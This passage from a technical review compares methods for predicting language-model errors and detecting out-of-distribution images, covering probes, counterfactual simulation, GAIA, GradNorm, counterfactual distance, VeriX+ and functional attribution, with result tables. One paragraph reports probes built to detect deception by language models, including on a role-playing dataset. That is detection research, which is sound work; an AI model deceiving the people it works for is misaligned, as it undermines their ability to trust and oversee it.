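Huang and colleagues compared their methods with two baselines that need no knowledge of the mechanism. One was the model's confidence, the probability it gave to the words of its answer. The other was an ordinary probe, a linear classifier trained on right and wrong answers to predict correctness from the activations at the prompt's last token. The table gives AUROCs for the familiar prompts and for seven of the ten shifts they tested. The confidence column uses the best of four variants.

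| Prompts | Confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, familiar | 0.935 | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.999 |
| Names, Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Price range, familiar | 0.804 | 0.955 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| Price range, other currency | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Cities, familiar | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.603 | 0.908 |
| Cities, other language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
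| Cities, examples from Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple choice, familiar | 0.810 | 0.804 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
| Multiple choice, misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, familiar | 0.682 | 0.940 | 0.774 | 0.919 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, reworded request | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

On familiar prompts, the ordinary probe beat counterfactual simulation on three of the five tasks. The probe usually lost much of its accuracy under the shifts, and counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten. Value probing was less successful, averaging 0.75 over all ten shifts, only slightly above the ordinary probe's 0.71.

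Counterfactual simulation differs from the ordinary probe in several ways, so the table can't show how much of its advantage comes from knowing the mechanism. Huang and colleagues came closer to isolating this when they trained the same kind of correctness probe on the activations they had located with interventions. Using these locations helped the probe generalise on the names, price and city tasks, where they differed from the prompt's last token, and raised its average AUROC under the six shifts from 0.70 to 0.81.

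The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence scores depends on how severe the shift is. In the city task, Huang and colleagues put two example cities from one country in the prompt before asking about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy fell from 90% to 89%, and the best confidence score had an AUROC of 0.933, compared with 0.932 for counterfactual simulation. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUROC of confidence to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. Huang and colleagues chose shifts that noticeably lowered accuracy, so their averages reflect severe shifts more than mild ones.

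Locations where swaps worked better were generally better at predicting whether an OOD answer was correct, but some early layers with strong causal effects predicted this poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes the steps in those layers easily whether or not it answers correctly.

### Larger models and harder tasks

Counterfactual simulation requires a known mechanism. Huang and colleagues took theirs from earlier research, and the method did best on the names task, where the mechanism is well understood. On multiple-choice questions, the only known mechanism was the step that selects an option, which is the same for law and algebra. On familiar questions of this kind, the method did slightly worse than the model's confidence. The tasks with the clearest gains are also easy to check without looking inside the model. A few lines of code can find the unrepeated name or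 compare three numbers, and a list of cities can supply the country. Multiple-choice answers can't be checked this way, so a predictor of correctness would be more useful there, but the gain was small.

The method also takes a lot of computation, because every new prompt needs a further run of the model for each familiar prompt in the comparison. Huang and colleagues did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model for this reason. With a 13-billion-parameter model, it reached 0.877 on familiar city prompts, compared with 0.649 for confidence.

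Results for ordinary probes on larger models are mixed. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five probes for deception. Three had a perfect AUROC on familiar data, but the best reached only 0.706 on a role-playing dataset, where the deception was in the content of the answers instead of the instructions. Another group's probe scored 0.964 on the same dataset with a 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model may explain the difference, but no controlled comparison isolates the effect of model size.

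*AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, a competition proposal by Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), cites both of the 2025 experiments and sets a much harder task. Entrants must predict whether a reasoning model that has solved an olympiad problem would still succeed if the problem changed, for example if a triangle had different side lengths. In early tests on an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe was right 58% of the time (with a margin of error of about 8 points) and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69% of the time (about 10 points), compared with 50% for guessing. The organisers scheduled the final results for 1 December 2026. They assume that a model's behaviour on the original problem will rarely be enough to identify brittle reasoning. They determine the correct answers by running the models on altered problems, which remains the obvious check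 wherever someone can write the alterations.

*PatternMiner* (2026) does include a comparison with an agent that had no access to the model's internals, though its aim was to discover mathematical rules. Two AI agents saw the same predictions from a small model trained on an algebra problem, and each wrote a general rule for solving it. One agent also saw what happened when the researchers swapped an attention head's output between examples. Its rule worked for 214 of 249 unseen pairs of examples, compared with 174 for the other agent's. The gap is large, but the test compared only one rule from each agent, so it can't show how reliably the extra information helps.

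### Judging interpretations by their predictions

Li and colleagues propose judging interpretations by how well they predict behaviour on unseen data, as well as by interventions. Lee and colleagues make a similar demand. They give the example of a neuron that makes a translation model write the masculine article for "the doctor". Suppose that every doctor in the training text is male and every man is a doctor. The neuron might then respond to doctors or to men, and no example in that text could distinguish the two. The two interpretations predict different behaviour for a female doctor, so an OOD test can show which is right. Only one of them implies that the model is biased. Lee and colleagues also rate attention as not falsifiable, reproducible or predictive, but the bracket experiment contradicts them on at least the last point.

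*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan et al., 2026) treats prediction as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, because someone could predict a model's properties by fitting a curve to past training runs without knowing what causes them. In the bracket experiment, for example, the training settings gave the best predictions in the random split, but knowing that two-layer models usually learn the nested rule doesn't explain why they do. This may not matter for model selection, since a developer who only wants the model that generalises better can use any predictor that works.

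## Flagging unfamiliar images from attribution gradients

OOD detection needs only one number per input, which a program can compute without anyone reading an explanation. *GAIA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed computing it from the gradients behind saliency maps. In the paper's own tests, the method beat the standard detectors by a wide margin on small images. Results from other researchers' tests are more mixed, and it is doubtful that the method uses the explanation at all.

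### Three scores that need no explanation

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_C into probabilities, p_k = exp(f_k) / Σⱼ exp(f_j). The simplest detector takes the highest probability and flags the image if it is low:

S_softmax(x) = max_k p_k

The energy score combines all the logits before the conversion to probabilities, and again a low value counts as unfamiliar:

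S_energy(x) = log Σ_k exp(f_k)

The nearest-neighbour detector compares the image's internal features, z(x), with those of the training images. It measures the distance to the k-th closest one, z₍ₖ₎, and flags the image if that distance is large:

S_kNN(x) = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖

The first two scores can disagree. Suppose one image has the logits 10, 2 and 0, and another has 5, −3 and −5. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the highest probability is 0.9996 for both images. The energy scores are about 10 and 5, so a threshold between them would flag only the second image.

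### From a saliency map to a score

Chen, Li and colleagues started from Grad-CAM, which weights a network's feature maps by their average gradients. On a familiar photograph it highlighted the object, but on a photograph of something outside the model's classes the map looked meaningless. They then looked for differences in the gradients themselves. For the predicted class c and the cell in row i and column j of feature map k, the gradient is

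g_ij^k = ∂S_c / ∂A_ij^k

where S_c is the class's logit and A_ij^k is the value in the cell. Unfamiliar images produced far fewer gradients of exactly zero, especially in the deeper layers. The average gradient of each feature map was also noisier for these images, with more extreme values.

The first score, GAIA-Z, uses the zeros. For each feature map of width W and height H, it computes the share of cells whose gradient is not zero:

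Z_k = (number of cells with g_ij^k ≠ 0) / (W · H)

For example, suppose the network takes a 2 by 2 feature map, sets negative cells to zero (the ReLU function), averages the four results and multiplies the average by 2 to get the map's contribution to the class score. The gradient is then 2/4 = 0.5 for a positive cell and 0 for a negative one.

| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
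| Top row of the map | 3, −1 | 1, 1.5 |
| Bottom row of the map | −2, −1 | −0.2, 0.5 |
| Contribution to the class score | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradients, top row | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Gradients, bottom row | 0, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Share of non-zero gradients | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The map adds the same amount to the class score for both images, but the share of non-zero gradients is three times as high for the unfamiliar image.

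A real network has hundreds of feature maps in several layers. GAIA collects their values in a matrix Λ, with one row per layer, and takes its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

score = √(Σ Λ_lk²)

If a second feature map had shares of 0.5 for the familiar image and 1 for the unfamiliar one, the scores would be √(0.25² + 0.5²) = 0.56 and √(0.75² + 1²) = 1.25. Squaring gives large entries more influence. A plain sum worked less well, which Chen, Li and colleagues attribute to the many small values from early layers.

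The second score, GAIA-A, uses the averages. It replaces the predicted class's logit with the sum of the log probabilities of all the classes, and splits the calculation at the network's last feature map. The inner part, a_k, is the average gradient of that last map with respect to feature map k. The output part, b, is the average gradient of the summed log probabilities with respect to the last map. The entry for feature map k is

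|a_k| / √|b|

Unfamiliar images tend to have a larger inner part and a smaller output part, so dividing the inner part by the square root of the output part widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. If a familiar image has a_k = 0.02 and b = 0.04, its entry is 0.02/√0.04 = 0.1. If an unfamiliar one has a_k = 0.03 and b = 0.01, its entry is 0.03/√0.01 = 0.3. Neither version of GAIA needs training images or tuning, whereas a nearest-neighbour detector must store features from the training set.

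In a theoretical argument, Chen, Li and colleagues also write attributions as terms of a Taylor expansion and show that a feature whose gradient is zero throughout the analysis gets zero importance. This explains how zero gradients affect an attribution, but not why an unfamiliar image should have fewer of them, so the case for GAIA depends on experiments.

### Results against the baselines

Chen, Li and colleagues tested classifiers for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. FPR95 here is the percentage of unfamiliar images that the detector misses. The table averages it over five collections of unfamiliar images for each CIFAR classifier and four for ImageNet. ReAct and ASH are stronger detectors that alter the network's activations before scoring, and GradNorm is an earlier gradient method.

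| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 50.58 | 82.84 | 76.96 |
| Energy | 39.79 | 83.29 | 71.03 |
| Nearest neighbours | 33.24 | 77.25 | 54.32 |
| GradNorm | 64.31 | 86.32 | 54.70 |
| ReAct | 26.75 | 74.51 | 57.66 |
| ASH | 26.36 | 80.70 | 32.18 |
| GAIA-Z | 3.26 | 29.10 | 52.92 |
| GAIA-A | 12.73 | 68.97 | 37.42 |

The paper claims reductions of 23.10% on CIFAR-10 and 45.41% on CIFAR-100. These are percentage-point differences from the best competing detector on each dataset (26.36 − 3.26 and 74.51 − 29.10). The proportional reductions are larger, about 88% and 61%. The 17.28% reduction claimed on ImageNet is also in percentage points, but it compares GAIA-A only with GradNorm. ASH missed fewer unfamiliar images than GAIA-A on ImageNet, although Chen, Li and colleagues point out that ASH needs careful tuning.

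GAIA-Z also had some failures that the averages don't show. With a second type of network, WideResNet-40, it missed 53.31% of the images from Tiny ImageNet on the CIFAR-10 task, compared with 38.14% for nearest neighbours. On the CIFAR-100 task it missed 87.06%, compared with 76.94% for softmax probability. Tiny ImageNet shows everyday objects, much as CIFAR does, and Zhang and colleagues class it as a hard case in their OpenOOD benchmark. GAIA-Z did much better with this network on house numbers and textures, which look unlike the training images. On ImageNet, it missed only 11.32% of the textures, about the same as nearest neighbours (11.56%), but between 64% and 71% of the images in the other three collections.

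In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) retested GAIA on publicly available models, including a CIFAR-100 classifier first trained on a large general collection of images. The table averages results over six collections of unfamiliar images.

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 68.98 | 82.13 |
| Energy | 58.41 | 85.51 |
| Nearest neighbours | 32.77 | 92.19 |
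| GAIA-A | 69.80 | 81.32 |
| GAIA-Z | 78.69 | 63.97 |

Neither version of GAIA beat softmax probability on this model. On three of the six collections, GAIA-Z had an AUROC below 50%, so it tended to rank the unfamiliar images as more familiar than the CIFAR-100 ones. The pattern of zeros it relies on can therefore reverse.

The original result held up on a model without this general training. With a ResNet-34 trained only on CIFAR-100, GAIA-Z detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 97.34%, close to the 97.06% in the original paper and well above nearest neighbours (87.26%) and softmax probability (83.40%). Seleznova and colleagues suggest that general training gives a network better features, which suppress the odd behaviour that detectors such as GAIA rely on. The better features instead help methods that measure distance from the training data. Seleznova and colleagues were promoting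 their own detector, which gave them some reason to show the weaknesses of others, but their use of public models and datasets limits how far they could have favoured it.

The choice of detector therefore depends on how the classifier was made. On this evidence, developers who adapt a general-purpose model to a new task, as many do, would do better with nearest neighbours.

### GradNorm without the gradient

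GradNorm comes from Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*. It measures how strongly the last layer's weights, W, would have to change to alter how far the prediction lies from an even spread over the classes:

S_GradNorm(x) = ‖∂KL(u ‖ p) / ∂W‖₁

Here u is the distribution that gives every class the same probability, KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The gradient tends to be larger for familiar images, whose predictions are further from u. GradNorm differentiates with respect to the weights, so it does not score parts of the image and is not an attribution.

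Huang and colleagues proved that their score is the product of two simple quantities. With h for the features entering the last layer,

S_GradNorm(x) = (1/C) · Σᵢ |hᵢ| · Σⱼ |1 − C · pⱼ|

The first sum measures the size of the features, and the second measures how far the probabilities are from even. In a classifier with four classes, a familiar image might have features that add up to 20 and probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The second sum is then 3.6, and the score is 20 × 3.6/4 = 18. An unfamiliar image might have features that add up to 15 and probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The second sum is then 1.2, and the score is 15 × 1.2/4 = 4.5. An ordinary run of the classifier produces all the values needed for the score, so there is no need to compute a gradient.

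On ImageNet, the size of the features alone had an AUROC of 74.65%, the second factor alone 81.66%, and their product 86.31%, compared with 82.74% for the energy score. Huang and colleagues took this as evidence that gradients combine useful information from two sources. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) argued in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that only the combination matters. Multiplying the size of the features by the energy score beat GradNorm on all four ImageNet comparisons, with an average AUROC of 87.9% against 86.4%. On six pairs of smaller image collections, GradNorm's second factor alone averaged 93.5%, compared with 90.6% for GradNorm itself.

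Igoe and colleagues also found evidence against a common justification for gradient methods, which is that an unfamiliar image should require large changes throughout the network because the network has not learned to extract the right features. If so, gradients from the whole network should detect unfamiliar images better than gradients from the last layer alone. They designed a score that measured how hard it would be to learn the new image along with one training image from each class. Its average AUROC was 92.5% with the last layer and 78.7% with the whole network.

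The OpenOOD benchmark also tests GradNorm. The test is not independent, because Yixuan Li, one of GradNorm's three inventors, co-authored the benchmark, but this is unlikely to have biased the results against GradNorm. Zhang and colleagues divided unfamiliar images into near ones, which are hard to distinguish from the training data, and far ones, which are easier. The figures are AUROCs.

| Training images | Softmax, near | GradNorm, near | Softmax, far | GradNorm, far |
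|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 | 54.90 | 90.73 | 57.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 | 70.13 | 77.76 | 69.14 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.34 | 72.75 | 90.13 | 84.26 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 76.02 | 72.96 | 85.23 | 90.25 |

GradNorm beat softmax probability in only one of the eight comparisons, far images on the full ImageNet, a setting similar to that of its original tests. On CIFAR-10 it did about as well as guessing. GAIA's large lead over GradNorm on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of GAIA's value, and its lead over nearest neighbours is better evidence.

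### Whether GAIA uses the explanation

The analysis of GradNorm doesn't settle the question for GAIA, which uses gradients that do belong to an explanation method. But GAIA discards the spatial information that makes a saliency map readable. Randomly shuffling the gradients within each feature map would make a heat map drawn from them meaningless, but it wouldn't change the share of non-zero gradients or the average, so both GAIA scores would stay the same. Neither score therefore depends on whether the highlighted cells lie on the dog or on the sky behind it.

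One of Chen, Li and colleagues' own experiments supports the same conclusion. On ImageNet, they scored images by the average gradients for the predicted class alone, which are essentially the weights that Grad-CAM uses to draw its map. The AUROC was 78.08%, slightly below the 79.29% for softmax probability. The inner part of GAIA-A alone reached 84.62%, the output part alone 84.46%, and the two together 91.90%. The improvement therefore came from changes that move the score away from the explanation a user would see.

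Some of it may also come from the model's confidence. GAIA-A differentiates a sum of log probabilities, which is the same quantity that GradNorm differentiates, apart from a constant and a scaling factor. In GradNorm, that gradient can be computed from the features and the output without differentiation. GAIA-A's inner part also depends on gradients through the earlier layers, so the same simplification does not remove all of its gradients.

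GAIA-Z may also have a simple substitute. In the 2 by 2 example, a cell has a non-zero gradient exactly when its value is positive, so counting the positive cells would give the same score without computing gradients. Deeper in a real network, a gradient is zero when every route from the cell to the class score passes through an inactive unit, so the zeros also depend on the later layers. A count of inactive units would still be a natural baseline for GAIA-Z, but the main comparisons did not include one.

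This dependence on inactive units could also limit the method to certain networks. Chen, Li and colleagues report that GAIA does worse on vision transformers, and say this is because attribution methods are difficult to apply to them. Another possible reason is that these networks usually replace ReLU with a smooth function whose gradient is almost never exactly zero, which would leave GAIA-Z with few zeros to count.

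### Whether explanations break down on unfamiliar inputs

GAIA was based on the premise that explanations become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, expected the same for text and tested this by measuring faithfulness. They trained a separate BERT language model on each of six collections of reviews to classify sentiment, then tested each model on reviews from its own collection and two others. They compared five attribution methods with a baseline that ranked the words at random.

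One of their measures, comprehensiveness, records how much the model's confidence falls without the most important words. Let p(ŷ|x) be the probability of the predicted label given the full text, p(ŷ|x∖R) the probability after masking the important words R, and p(ŷ|0) the probability given a blank input. When the full text gives the highest probability of the three, the formula is

comprehensiveness = [p(ŷ|x) − p(ŷ|x∖R)] / [p(ŷ|x) − p(ŷ|0)]

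If these probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the score is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. A second measure, sufficiency, is how well the important words alone preserve the prediction. Chrysostomou and Aletras averaged each measure over the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

Faithfulness often rose on unfamiliar reviews. The table gives the comprehensiveness scores of DeepLift explanations for a model trained on Yelp reviews. DeepLift is an attribution method that compares the network's activity with its activity on a blank input.

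| Test reviews | DeepLift | Random words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (familiar) | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| IMDB | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

DeepLift's faithfulness score was higher on the unfamiliar film reviews, but the score for random words rose by the same amount, so DeepLift's advantage did not change. The model's predictions had probably become easier to disturb by removing any words. Because the DeepLift score alone would suggest that its explanations were more faithful, Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend always reporting the random baseline.

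Other combinations gave different results. For a model trained on musical instrument reviews, DeepLift did slightly better than random on those reviews and slightly worse than random on grocery reviews. Attention weights multiplied by their gradients did better than randomly chosen words in every test, and for the Yelp model their advantage in comprehensiveness grew from 0.08 on familiar reviews to 0.15 on IMDB. A detector that treated low faithfulness as a sign of unfamiliar text would therefore have been unreliable.

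These shifts were milder than GAIA's. A film review still has a positive or negative label, whereas most of GAIA's unfamiliar images belonged to no class that the model knew. The Yelp model's F1 score fell only from 96.9 to 86.8 and 88.6 on the two other collections. Chrysostomou and Aletras cite more direct evidence from an earlier study by Adebayo and colleagues. It found that attributions for out-of-distribution images looked much like those for familiar ones and so could not be used to detect them. This conflicts with GAIA's motivating examples, in which the maps visibly broke down. A program might still detect differences in the gradients that people can't see in a map.

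### The Invisible Gorilla effect

The tests so far mostly used images from entirely different collections. A deployed classifier may also receive an ordinary image with something unexpected in it, such as ink on a skin photograph. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors on such images, including GAIA-A, GradNorm, softmax probability and nearest neighbours. They tried 3,795 detector settings on three types of network and three collections: skin photographs, chest X-rays, and photographs of metal nuts and pills.

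The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting basketball passes often missed a person in a gorilla suit. Later experiments found that people notice an unexpected object more often if it resembles what they are watching. Detectors also usually did better when the unexpected object resembled the part of the image that the classifier needed for its task.

To test this on skin photographs, Anthony and colleagues measured the average colour of the lesions, then sorted ink marks and colour charts (cards that photographers place beside the skin) by whether their colour was similar to that average. The table gives AUROCs for each detector's best setting, rounded to whole percentages.

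| Detector | Ink, similar colour | Ink, different colour | Chart, similar colour | Chart, different colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 86 | 70 | 91 | 91 |
| GradNorm | 76 | 72 | 75 | 71 |
| GAIA-A | 69 | 66 | 51 | 48 |

GAIA-A was close to guessing on the colour charts. It did worse than both nearest neighbours and GradNorm in every column, although it had beaten GradNorm on ImageNet. Nearest neighbours lost the most when the ink had a different colour, falling slightly behind GradNorm. On average, detectors that used hidden-layer features lost 7.1 points when the colour differed, compared with 1.5 points for those that used the model's output or its last features, a group that includes GAIA-A and GradNorm. The second group's smaller losses are a limited advantage, since many of its detectors also did poorly on objects with a similar colour.

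Images with different colours might also have differed in other ways, for example if doctors used black ink on different kinds of lesion. Anthony and colleagues therefore recoloured the charts digitally while keeping their texture, and most detectors still did better on the lesion-coloured versions. They also tested whether the effect depended on what the classifier had learned. They trained one set of chest X-ray classifiers to recognise enlarged hearts in ordinary images, where the heart is bright, and another set on copies with darkened hearts. They then added small squares to the test images and tried to detect them with the Mahalanobis score. For the ordinary classifiers, the AUROC was 6.31% lower for dark squares than for bright ones. For the classifiers trained on dark hearts, it was 4.28% lower for bright squares.

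Anthony and colleagues suggest that the cause is how some detectors measure distance. Colour changes tend to fall along directions in the network's features where the training images already vary a lot. Detectors such as the Mahalanobis score give these directions less weight, so they underestimate how unusual the new colour is. Removing five colour-sensitive directions, identified using the charts, reduced the gap on ink marks for several detectors. Varying the colours of the training images helped some detectors and harmed others.

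The missed objects matter because the skin classifier's accuracy fell by about 20 points on images with purple ink and 9 points on those with black ink. A saliency map might help a developer anticipate which colours a detector is likely to miss by showing which region the classifier relies on. However, Anthony and colleagues located the lesions with a segmentation tool, and a developer can see that lesions are reddish without a saliency map.

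## Flagging unfamiliar inputs by the size or distance of an explanation

GAIA scores an image from the gradients behind a saliency map but discards most of what makes the map readable. Three other detectors use a whole explanation. One measures the distance to a counterfactual, another counts the pixels that guarantee a prediction, and the third measures how similar an input is to a set of trusted examples. The counterfactual detector beat the standard detectors by a wide margin on one dataset, though probably not for the reasons its inventors give.

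### Distance to a counterfactual

Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, detect unfamiliar inputs by measuring the smallest change to an input that would alter the prediction. A short distance suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Training tends to push familiar inputs away from the decision boundaries, where the predicted class switches, but it doesn't do this for unfamiliar inputs, which often end up closer to a boundary.

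Stoica and colleagues first considered measuring the distance in pixels, but the search was slow. They moved to the embedding, the list of numbers that the network's second-to-last layer produces for an image, and found that familiar and unfamiliar images were also easier to separate there. For an image with embedding z and predicted class c, the score is

S(x) = 1/(C − 1) · Σ_{y≠c} ‖CF(z, y) − z‖ / ‖z − μ‖

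Here C is the number of classes, CF(z, y) is the counterfactual for class y, and μ is the average embedding of the training images.

Suppose the embedding has two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the network predicts class A when z₁ is positive and class B when it is negative. The boundary is the line z₁ = 0. If the training images are spread around (4, 0) and (−4, 0), their average is (0, 0). The nearest counterfactual sets z₁ to 0 and leaves z₂ unchanged.

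| Image | Embedding | Counterfactual | Distance to counterfactual | Distance to average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | (4, 3) | (0, 3) | 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Unfamiliar, near the boundary | (1.4, 4.8) | (0, 4.8) | 1.4 | 5 | 0.28 |
| Unfamiliar, far from everything | (12, 5) | (0, 5) | 12 | 13 | 0.92 |

A threshold of 0.5 flags the second image but not the third, although the third is the least like the training data. A nearest-neighbour detector would flag the third image.

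Finding the smallest change takes too long in a real network, so Stoica and colleagues tried two approximations. NNCE takes the nearest training image of class y as the counterfactual. NICE copies features from that image into the input until the prediction changes, which gives a closer counterfactual. On CIFAR-10, the average score with NICE was 0.14 for familiar images and 0.07 for photographs of house numbers. With NNCE, the averages were 0.32 and 0.19.

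For each classifier, the table gives averages over four collections of unfamiliar images. FPR95 is again the share of unfamiliar images that a detector misses. ViM combines the embedding with the logits, and fDBD quickly estimates the distance to the decision boundaries.

| Detector | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC | ImageNet-200: FPR95 | ImageNet-200: AUROC |
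|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 31.54 | 90.68 | 56.98 | 79.32 | 45.28 | 87.01 |
| Energy | 42.15 | 90.98 | 54.70 | 81.49 | 43.62 | 88.06 |
| Nearest neighbours | 24.07 | 93.07 | 53.33 | 82.90 | 38.95 | 89.08 |
| ViM | 25.68 | 93.36 | 50.45 | 81.65 | 38.14 | 87.09 |
| fDBD | 23.81 | 93.16 | 51.42 | 81.95 | 35.01 | 90.21 |
| Counterfactual distance, NICE | 25.80 | 93.50 | 22.30 | 95.28 | – | – |
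| Counterfactual distance, NNCE | 29.47 | 91.26 | 13.79 | 97.05 | 33.55 | 92.55 |

The published average AUROC for nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10 is 89.24, but the four results it is based on average 93.07, the figure used here. On average, the counterfactual method is therefore about level with the best baselines on CIFAR-10. It did much better than those baselines on house numbers but worse on textures and scenes.

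On ImageNet-200, the detector's lead in FPR95 comes from a single collection, OpenImage-O, where it missed 1.55% of the images and the next best detector missed 27.20%. On the other three collections it missed an average of 44.2%, compared with 37.6% for fDBD and 41.0% for nearest neighbours, but its average AUROC was slightly higher than fDBD's (90.2% against 89.7%).

For CIFAR-100, NNCE did better than every baseline on all four collections and missed only 0.04% of the house numbers, compared with 46.37% for the next best detector. Every baseline had a lower AUROC with 100 classes than with ten, while NNCE's was almost 6 points higher. Stoica and colleagues suggest that having more boundaries makes the score more accurate. But when they used only the 25 most likely alternative classes, FPR95 rose only from 13.79% to 14.93%, so most of the boundaries contributed very little.

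They also credit the gain to a more precise measure of the distance to the boundary. Their own comparison is evidence against this, since NICE finds closer counterfactuals than NNCE but missed more images on CIFAR-100. The network they used, ResNet-18, converts the embedding into logits with a single linear layer, so the distance at which class y overtakes class c can be calculated exactly, without a search, as (f_c − f_y) / ‖w_c − w_y‖, where f stands for the logits and w for the layer's weights. If this distance explained the gain, fDBD should have done nearly as well, but it missed 51.42%.

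NNCE measures how far an image is from the nearest training images of the other classes, relative to its distance from the average. A nearest-neighbour search can compute this without an explanation method. It is unclear why NNCE works so well on CIFAR-100, and an independent replication would be more useful than another benchmark.

### The number of pixels that guarantee a prediction

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, a system whose explanations come with a mathematical guarantee. VeriX+ finds a set of pixels that is sufficient for the prediction. As long as those pixels stay fixed, changing each of the others by up to a small amount ε can't alter the predicted class. A verification program proves this for every possible change within the limit, whereas LIME tries only a sample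 of altered inputs. The set is also minimal, meaning that removing any pixel from it would break the guarantee, although a smaller set of different pixels may exist.

The size of this set is the detector's score, and a larger set counts as less familiar. Size might work because, in a linear model, it measures how close an input is to a decision boundary. Suppose an image has four pixels, and changing them by ε can reduce the predicted class's lead over its rival by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points respectively. If the lead is 7, the first three pixels can all vary, because together they remove only 6 points, so the explanation contains only the fourth. If the lead is 2, only the first pixel can vary, so the explanation contains the other three.

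Wu and colleagues tested a small network trained on handwritten digits from MNIST. They took 300 digits, 300 CIFAR-10 photographs and 300 traffic signs, converted the colour images to greyscale and cropped them to the size of the digits. Explanation size had an AUROC of 93% for detecting the photographs and 98% for the traffic signs, higher than softmax probability in both cases.

Softmax probability was the only baseline, and the task was easy. MNIST digits are white strokes on a mostly black background, and few photographs or traffic signs look like that. Counting the black pixels would probably separate them well and take almost no time. VeriX+ took 42 seconds on average to explain one prediction of a network of this kind, even though it was about ten times as fast as its predecessor. For a similarly small CIFAR-10 network, it took over six minutes. Running it on the networks in the previous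 table would require a much faster verifier.

Explanations also tend to be larger when the model misclassifies a familiar input. In another small MNIST network, they averaged 177 pixels for digits the network classified correctly and 399 for those it got wrong. Wu and colleagues reasonably present error detection as a second use of explanation size. But an operator can't tell from a large explanation alone whether the input is a photograph or a badly written 4.

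### Responses to changes in the weights

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, detect unfamiliar inputs by comparing them with a set of trusted examples. Their method adapts influence functions, which normally provide example-based explanations by estimating how much each training item affected a prediction. It replaces the training data with the trusted examples and treats an input as unfamiliar if none of them can account for it.

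The method starts from the trained weights and takes a random walk around them, changing them slightly at each step. To detect out-of-distribution inputs, it records how far each input's class probabilities move from their original values. If the network uses the same wing-detecting features for a new photograph of an airplane as for the trusted airplanes, damaging those features should change all of their predictions together. If the network processes an input differently, that input's predictions should change at different steps or by different amounts.

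Lyons Keenan and colleagues compare two records of these movements with the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2σ₁₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of the two records, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance. Suppose a trusted image's probabilities move by 1, 2 and 3 units at three steps, and a new image's move by 2, 4 and 6. An ordinary correlation would be 1, because the two records rise in proportion. The CCC is 0.36, because it also penalises the difference in size. The detector averages the new image's CCC over the trusted images.

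They tested two versions on the OpenOOD benchmark. One scores each input separately. The other compares all the test inputs with one another and with the trusted set, maps them so that inputs with similar responses lie close together, and measures each test input's distance from its nearest trusted neighbours. The figures are AUROCs.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
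|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution, separate inputs | 86.5 | 90.4 | 79.7 | 81.1 |
| Functional attribution, all inputs together | 85.2 | 93.9 | 76.9 | 86.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| Softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 |

Both versions did worse than all three baselines on near images. The second version did best on far images, for example scoring 86.2% on CIFAR-100 against 82.4% for nearest neighbours. But it had an advantage over the baselines, because a large group of unfamiliar images can form its own cluster on the map, which makes each one easier to spot. A system that has to accept or reject one image at a time would have to use the first version.

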